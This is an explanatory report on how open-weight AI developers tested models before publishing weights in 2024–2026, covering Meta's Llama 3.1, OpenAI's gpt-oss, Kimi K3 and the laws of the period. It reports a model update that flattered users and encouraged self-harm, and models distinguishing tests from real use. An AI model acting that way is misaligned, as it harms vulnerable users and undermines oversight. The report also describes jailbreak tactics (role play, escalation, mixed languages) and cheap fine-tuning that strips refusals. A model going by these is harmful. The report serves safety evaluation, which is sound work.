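# Voluntary pre-release testing and delays by open-weight AI developers, 2024–2026

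## What is tested before a model's weights are published, and why does it matter?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, billions of them in a large one, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, such as a chatbot or an API (a channel through which other programs send it requests). The developer can therefore monitor how people use the model and block their access.

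Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model for weak safeguards and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer can also delay publication or decide against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, noted that most such risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

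A model can be open-weight without being open source. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licences and without their training code. The weights alone are still enough for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning lets people with far less money adapt one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. They can also run it on their own machines, so they don't have to send sensitive data elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Strong models are harder cases, and the researchers estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

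### Why publishing weights differs from launching a service

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which hinders casual users, but doing so doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Fixes also reach only those who choose to install them.

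Publication also removes much of the protection. Service guardrails, the filters and monitoring around a hosted model, are not part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but anyone running the model can leave it off. The weights do include built-in safeguards, the refusals that the developer has trained into the model, but fine-tuning removes them, often very cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one research team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

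Researchers have had modest success in building refusals that survive fine-tuning. The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Even the resistance that the inventors report would not be much of an obstacle, because a run of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers might still struggle to find suitable training data, but it is still unclear whether this is a real bottleneck.

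A model's size gives some protection, because the largest open-weight models take serious hardware and skill to run, and even more to retrain. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer that the danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also point out that a single capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download.

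### The precautions available

For these reasons, prevention has to happen before release. A developer can use one or more of roughly eight precautions.

- In-house ability tests: the developer measures what its model can do in dangerous fields. The American company Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models on weapons and hacking, both for knowledge and for the ability to apply it, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts.
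- Outside red-teaming: independent specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Four organisations had early access to Inkling, among them FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
- Government testing: a public body examines the model. The British and American testing bodies jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI of Beijing, when it was already running as a hosted service and its weights were still to come, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* records.
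- A worst-case fine-tuning test: the developer trains its own model toward harmful ability, to estimate what an attacker could reach. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.
- Removal of dangerous training data: the developer keeps hazardous material out of what the model learns from. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.
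- Staged release: access widens in steps. The same model opened in October 2026 on Moonshot's own services, with the weights promised by 4 November, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced.
- Delay: the weights wait until some condition is met. The Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then opened it more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. That is the account of Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.AI.
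- Withholding: the weights stay private. A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek posted on 3 December 2026 rules out publishing a model that matches the closed frontier in a dangerous field, unless analysis shows an adequate safety margin. The document had gone from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. Removing data before training changes the model an attacker receives, since fine-tuning cannot restore what the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this removal was ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training.

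Results in practice have been less consistent. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues then found that the model scored no lower on biology than its general ability would predict. A model trained without data on a subject can also answer questions about it when a user supplies a textbook. Hacking may be the hardest field to filter, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it among the open problems. So a developer's statement that it removed such data shows little about the finished model's abilities until someone tests them.

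The value of a staged release depends on what the developer does between stages. Thinking Machines describes a fairly complete sequence: access for a limited group of users, then monitored public access, then publication of the weights if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning can serve as an intermediate stage. Customers train the model on the provider's machines, where the provider can still monitor them and revoke access. This gives outsiders most of the freedom they would have with the weights, and it shows the developer what people do with the model once they can alter it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's publication date was announced on launch day and was less than two weeks away, which left much less opportunity to learn from earlier stages.

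### Ability tests and refusal tests

Developers publish many safety scores, and a high score can mean two different things. In a refusal test, the tester sends the model harmful requests to see whether it declines, and counts how often its answer is safe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored a perfect 1.000 on the requests about violent crime in one standard test of this kind.

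An ability test measures whether a model can do a harmful task, or a harmless one that requires the same skill. In one test that OpenAI used, the model reads about a laboratory procedure that contains deliberate errors and the failed result it produced, then must work out how to fix the procedure. The testers compared its answers with those of 19 scientists with doctorates.

A model's refusals can completely hide what it is able to do. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which consists of long written questions about creating biological threats. Wallace and colleagues explain that it scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it to comply and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the baseline set by human experts, though it stayed below the experts on some other biology tests. With mild adjustment, the team also brought refusals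 of unsafe requests close to 0% while maintaining the model's scores on ordinary science questions.

A refusal score measures a safeguard that the developer of a closed model can maintain and back up with filters. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove that safeguard, and the underlying ability remains permanently available. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model.

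Refusal tests still have some value because many people will run the model without modifying it, and for them the refusals work as well as refusals ever do.

The government assessment of Kimi K3 tested both its hacking ability and its safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind the leading American models at hacking but better than any earlier open-weight model, and that its safeguards did not block the attacks the testers asked for. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, given initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network. A company running a closed model could respond to the missing refusals with more training or a filter, but someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid both.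 The attack success rate is therefore more informative than the missing refusals once the weights are published.

An ordinary ability test also gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it than the testers did. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues list among the reasons pre-release testing has grown less reliable. A worst-case fine-tuning test comes closer to measuring a model's full ability, but its result still depends on how hard the developer tried.

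Many developers decide whether a model's test scores show too much risk by considering its marginal risk, which is the risk that its release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Even a model with dangerous abilities has a low marginal risk if people could already do any harm it enables with another freely downloadable model.

### Three questions for any release

A test finished after a model's weights are published can warn defenders and inform the next release, but it comes too late to change the release of that model. Dates are more useful than descriptions for establishing whether the test came first, because a company may call a model "released" when it opens the hosted service, when it publishes the weights, or both.

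Attackers can modify a model once its weights are published, so it matters whether the developer tested a modified version. DeepSeek's policy provides for a "no-guardrail evaluation", with filters switched off, of every model whose weights it plans to publish, as 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. But a model without its filters still has its trained refusals, which an attacker would also remove. Few developers have reported testing a model with its refusals removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published a harmful fine-tuning test conducted before release. Thinking Machines also reports one for Inkling. People can also alter a model by merging it with another or pruning parts of it, but researchers have paid much less attention to what an attacker could gain from these methods.

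Outsiders can rarely be sure whether a test result could have stopped a release, since developers write up the models they publish and a model that failed its tests may leave no public trace. Signs that it could have include a limit fixed before testing began and a body with the authority to block the release. OpenAI had a defined threshold for gpt-oss, which it calls High capability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that the model did not reach that threshold. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and released it. The company had not yet published its stop conditions, the findings that would lead it to hold a model back.

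## How voluntary were these precautions?

When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, no law in the United States or the European Union required it to test the model first. By December 2026, European law required tests of the largest models, California required a published report, and a similar New York law was weeks from taking effect. China had separate filing rules for public AI services. Whether a precaution was voluntary therefore depends on its date, where the developer did business and what it had already promised.

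### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven American companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the first promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. They committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out partly by independent experts. Eight more companies, including IBM, NVIDIA and the image-model developer Stability AI, joined that September, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

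Where the July 2023 White House commitments referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released. A developer could therefore release a model weaker than GPT-4 without being obliged to test it. Meta had released one such model, Llama 2, three days before it signed. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation covered the same issues.

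Sixteen companies made more detailed promises at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not deploy the model. By the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company also had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

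The commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Companies choose their own tests and thresholds, must consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and don't have to wait for any set period before a release. The only provision on model weights is that companies should protect unreleased ones, so publishing weights doesn't violate the commitments. Companies must also consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which ought to include fine-tuning by an attacker, but the commitments don't mention it.

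The definition of "frontier AI" leaves a larger gap. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a developer could argue that most open-weight models fall outside the commitments.

Many of the main open-weight developers signed anyway. The UK government's list of sixteen signatories includes Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, France's Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI. It does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

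METR (2025), an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, although xAI's was still a draft. The six without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, and four of them were publishing open weights. These four faced no penalty for failing to publish a framework, and they still had none by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though IBM had summarised its existing governance practices.

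Publishing a framework also required fairly little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks, with a median of about 18%, and found their commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records that Meta has a framework but that the extent of its implementation is unclear.

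### What American governments declined to require

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closest to making these precautions a federal duty. A developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to report the training and its red-team test results to the government. The order set no minimum for those tests and gave officials no power to stop a release. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Meta's count, well under the threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

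The same order had called for recommendations from the Commerce Department on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published them on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta's release, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave the weights of current models unrestricted, gather evidence about their risks, and prepare to act if the evidence changed. As a result, developers faced no new testing or disclosure requirements.

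California came much closer to a mandate with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before making such a model public, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have required the developer's testing procedure to address what others might do by modifying the model, which is the central problem with open weights.

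Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. So for the rest of 2024, American developers had no legal duty to test models before publishing their weights.

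### The laws that took effect

#### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They cover any developer, wherever it is based, that places a model on the European market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market.

The Act has two tiers. The first applies to every developer. It requires them to document their models for regulators and for companies building on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the other two. The first tier does not require safety testing of these models.

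Developers lose the exemption when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. They must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. The article requiring testing doesn't specify when it must happen, but the Act's preamble says developers should evaluate the model particularly before it first reaches the market. This is the closest thing to a pre-release testing mandate that any open-weight developer faced between 2024 and 2026.

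A strong model can fall below the threshold if its developer trains it efficiently. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base for its well-known R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but the developer has no duty to test until it does. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it published the model before August 2025.

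The Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption if the licence restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence probably fails this test. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, it requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a "separate agreement" with Moonshot.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should write a risk report before putting a systemic-risk model on the market, run tests that try to match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and in most cases use outside evaluators. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories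 in August 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has the same duties under the Act, but must show some other way that it meets them.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order the model's withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded, so the fines and the duty to test probably matter more for these models.

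#### California and New York

California's SB 53, a disclosure law, has applied since January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and any part that outside evaluators played. Smaller developers of such models must publish a more basic report. Under the law, deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights triggers the reporting requirement.

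SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test, so a company that promises little in its framework has little to comply with. But if a company promises a particular test before release, it can face a penalty for skipping it. The Seoul commitments had no such penalty. SB 53's threshold for training compute is ten times the European one, and Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach it.

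New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian model closely. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to amendments removing the ban. The law therefore requires disclosure but no specific test before release, and it bound nobody between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026.

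### Agreements with Washington in 2026

Federal policy stayed voluntary, but the government became more involved. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it evaluate models before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

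Developers frequently give CAISI a version of their model with safeguards reduced or removed. An attacker could make something similar from open weights, so this arrangement would suit open-weight models well. But CAISI has not announced any requirement that developers submit every model or wait for its findings before release. Its agreement with Google does not mean that it tested any particular open-weight Google model. It had announced no such agreement with Meta, NVIDIA, Mistral or any Chinese developer, though it can test their models once they are publicly available. According to Just Security, it tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release. CAISI's parent agency can write testing guidelines but cannot make them binding.

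An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second channel. It directs agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government may then have such a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off a signing event for the earlier version, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

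Participation is voluntary, though the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider building the 30 days into their release schedules. The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Outsiders therefore could not check how it treats models whose weights are about to be released.

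The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees everyone involved (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*).

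The accord originally had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord asks for monitoring and audits in general, but it doesn't specify any test or waiting period before a company publishes weights.

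The table shows which open-weight developers had joined each arrangement.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Framework by March 2025 | EU Code, August 2025 | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
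| xAI | No | Yes | Draft | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Joined later | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Allen Institute, Thinking Machines | No | No | No | No | No | No |

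### What a precaution proves when a law is pending

A developer may test a model because it worries that the model could cause harm, because it expects a law to require the test soon, or because it hopes to persuade legislators that no law is needed. Readers cannot tell these motives apart from the published test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer tests nine releases in ten whatever the law says, while an indifferent one normally tests three in ten but tests eight in ten while a bill is before the legislature. When no bill is pending, the careful developer is three times as likely as the indifferent one to test a given release (0.9 ÷ 0.3). While a bill is pending, the ratio falls to about 1.1, so an observer can learn almost nothing from a test about which kind of developer ran it.

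Most of the well-known releases came while governments were considering or introducing AI rules. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B while California was debating SB 1047, which Meta opposed, and a week before NTIA advised on restricting open weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the European duties began and while SB 53 was before California's legislature. Meta and Microsoft published their safety frameworks in February 2025, while European officials were overseeing the drafting of a Code under which developers would be expected to produce much the same document.

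It is also unclear how voluntary the 2026 accord was. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it himself. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken less than two weeks before the signing, worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that hires an auditor this December may be preparing for such laws or trying to prevent them.

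Omissions are easier to interpret. Mistral and Zhipu promised a framework by February 2025 and didn't publish one, so a public promise without a penalty was not enough to make them follow through. The months between January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and August 2025, when the European rules began, are also fairly informative, because American developers had fewer legal duties then than at any later point. The European rules may even have encouraged them to release models sooner, since developers got two extra years to comply for any model on the market before 2 August 2025.

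Precautions are better evidence of free choice when they come from developers outside most of these arrangements. Thinking Machines had joined none of those in the table, yet it ran a harmful fine-tuning test on Inkling and gave four outside organisations early access. It may still have been under legal and commercial pressure, since it is an American company that released the model when SB 53 and the AI Act were already in force, and a new developer has customers to reassure.

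## What did Meta do before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, and did any government test it first?

Before publishing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, Meta tested whether the model would help people make weapons or break into computers, and found no significant benefit to attackers. Neither Meta nor the British or American testing bodies have reported a government test before that date.

Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest open-weight model of its day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's research paper on the model, reports that human raters judged its answers about even with those of an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The paper also gives the fullest account of the safety tests.

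### The weapons study

Meta ran an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Each plan had to cover acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience.

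The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams had the internet and a Llama 3 model, either the 405B or the 70B. Their model could run code and search both the web and hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of escaping detection. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds, to reduce individual bias.

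The teams with Llama did not write significantly better plans. This was also true for the 405B model alone, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

The study was well designed for its time, since it had a proper control group and gave the model the tools a real attacker might attach. Meta says it ran a preliminary study to work out how large a sample it needed, but the paper reports neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers can't check how big an effect the main study might have missed.

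Other studies had similar results. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review from that December, found no significant increase in risk in any study that had compared access to a language model with access to the internet. One of those studies had 45 participants. Small studies tend to miss moderate effects, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for their short duration and for samples as small as 8 to 10 people. Six hours of planning is also weak evidence of what a model could add over weeks of laboratory work.

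Better support for Meta's conclusion came a year later from outside the company. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models could find and fix mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. The 405B model scored below human experts on all seven measures, usually by a wide margin. Its highest score was 45.4, on a measure where the experts scored 79.0. These results are for the model as Meta released it, and further training might have narrowed the gap.

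### The hacking tests

On release day, Meta's security researchers published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), which describes an uplift study with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3.1 405B.

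With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack.

This is weak evidence that the model made no difference to novices. Success rates varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first might have inflated the model's apparent benefit. But some volunteers may have had to rush the second hour because it ran into their meetings, which might have hidden a benefit. A separate control group, like the one in the weapons study, would have dealt with both problems.

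The researchers also tested what the models could do with little or no human help:

- Simulated ransomware attack: Llama 3 had to break into a Windows server with known weaknesses. It found open ports, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.
- Phishing: the model tried to trick a victim, played by another language model, into a security mistake. Human graders gave the 405B model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. An AI judge counted 14% of the 405B model's attempts as successful.
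- Finding and exploiting software flaws: the 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20%, though only on toy programs far smaller than real software.

Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a blog post from release day, says that none of the hacking evaluations detected a "meaningful uplift in actor abilities". But only the volunteer study compared people with and without the model. The other tests measured the model's own ability, and in one it was the best of the models tested. Those other tests support a narrower claim, which Wan and colleagues also make, that Llama 3 was about as risky as comparable models already available.

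### Red-teaming, child safety and the filters

Meta's red team included specialists in security, attacks on machine learning systems, and harmful content in particular languages and countries. The team found that long conversations drew out more harmful answers than single questions. Fictional scenarios, role play, and gradual escalation from a harmless request often got harmful answers too. Mixing languages in one prompt also made the model less likely to refuse. Meta used these findings to improve its refusal training and internal tests.

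A team of experts did similar work on child safety, and Meta fine-tuned the model in response. The paper describes the team's method but doesn't report how often the model failed. It does include Meta's general refusal results, from sets of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Meta kept the prompts private and didn't name the rival models, and it acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the figures.

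Meta published three filters with the model. Llama Guard 3 checks users' requests and the model's answers for harmful content. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override the model's instructions, and Code Shield detects insecure code. In English, Llama Guard 3 cut the rate of answers that broke Meta's rules by 86% but roughly doubled the rate of refusals for harmless requests.

These filters help companies that build products on Llama, but they don't restrain someone running the model privately. The red team's work is also limited, because it focused mainly on attacks through prompts, and anyone with the weights can also retrain the model.

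### What Meta left untested

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), which credits Meta for testing voluntarily but argues that the company seemed to have tested only the version with its refusals intact. The group saw no sign that Meta had checked whether the model could help with biological weapons once someone had removed those refusals, and it called the testing "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

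The criticism is slightly too broad. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3, without safety training, so that refusals would not hide its ability. But they don't mention using this version in the volunteer study or the ransomware simulation, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't mention using it in the weapons study. Some teams in the weapons study may therefore have got less help because the model refused to answer, a possibility Meta could have ruled out by using the helpful-only version.

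The objection holds for fine-tuning, because neither paper describes a worst-case fine-tuning test. Wan and colleagues say that they did not explore fine-tuning in the ransomware simulation, and that skilled attackers who did so might have more success. Meta also published the base model, which had not gone through safety training. It is harder to use than the finished chatbot, but it gave attackers a starting point with no refusals to remove.

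Meta's conclusion about weapons was probably correct, given how far the model trailed experts in the later laboratory tests. But Meta had not shown that the conclusion would hold if attackers altered the model. Meta also had not published a threshold for holding a model back, so outsiders cannot tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

### The government tests came afterwards

At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Meta and other companies agreed in principle to an arrangement for governments to test new models before and after deployment, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to develop tests together. Their plans included a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024).

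In its blog post of 23 July 2024, Meta mentions outside experts and names the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of US AISI, as a partner in developing common definitions and evaluations. The post does not mention a government test of the model. In August, US AISI announced its first early-access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to rule out. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its account of its first year, reports "several pre-deployment tests" without listing the models. The institute also uses code names for companies and individual tests, so it could have tested Llama privately. But Meta would have had good reason to mention such a test in its post about releasing the model responsibly. The most reasonable reading is that no government tested the model before its release.

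The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first government tests of Llama 3.1 405B on record in October and November 2024, more than two months after Meta released the weights. They ran them for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the findings appeared on 20 November in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

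The institutes wanted to practise testing a model together, not to find out whether Llama was dangerous, and they chose three public tests that had little to do with weapons or hacking. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU measures performance in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to separate strong models, but this didn't matter for a practice run.

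The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores for the first two tests:

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The differences on GSM8K were unintentional. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

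On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team gave it detailed instructions, had it reason step by step, and spent extra time improving its prompts for this test. The American team's F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, was over nine points higher than the British team's.

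The American team also ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, and the institutes thought examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently.

All three institutes tested the same model, so the nine-point gap on SQuAD2.0 came from differences in how they tested it. A developer that uses basic prompts to test its own model could likewise find much less ability than a determined user would. This could change a release decision if the result is close to a threshold.

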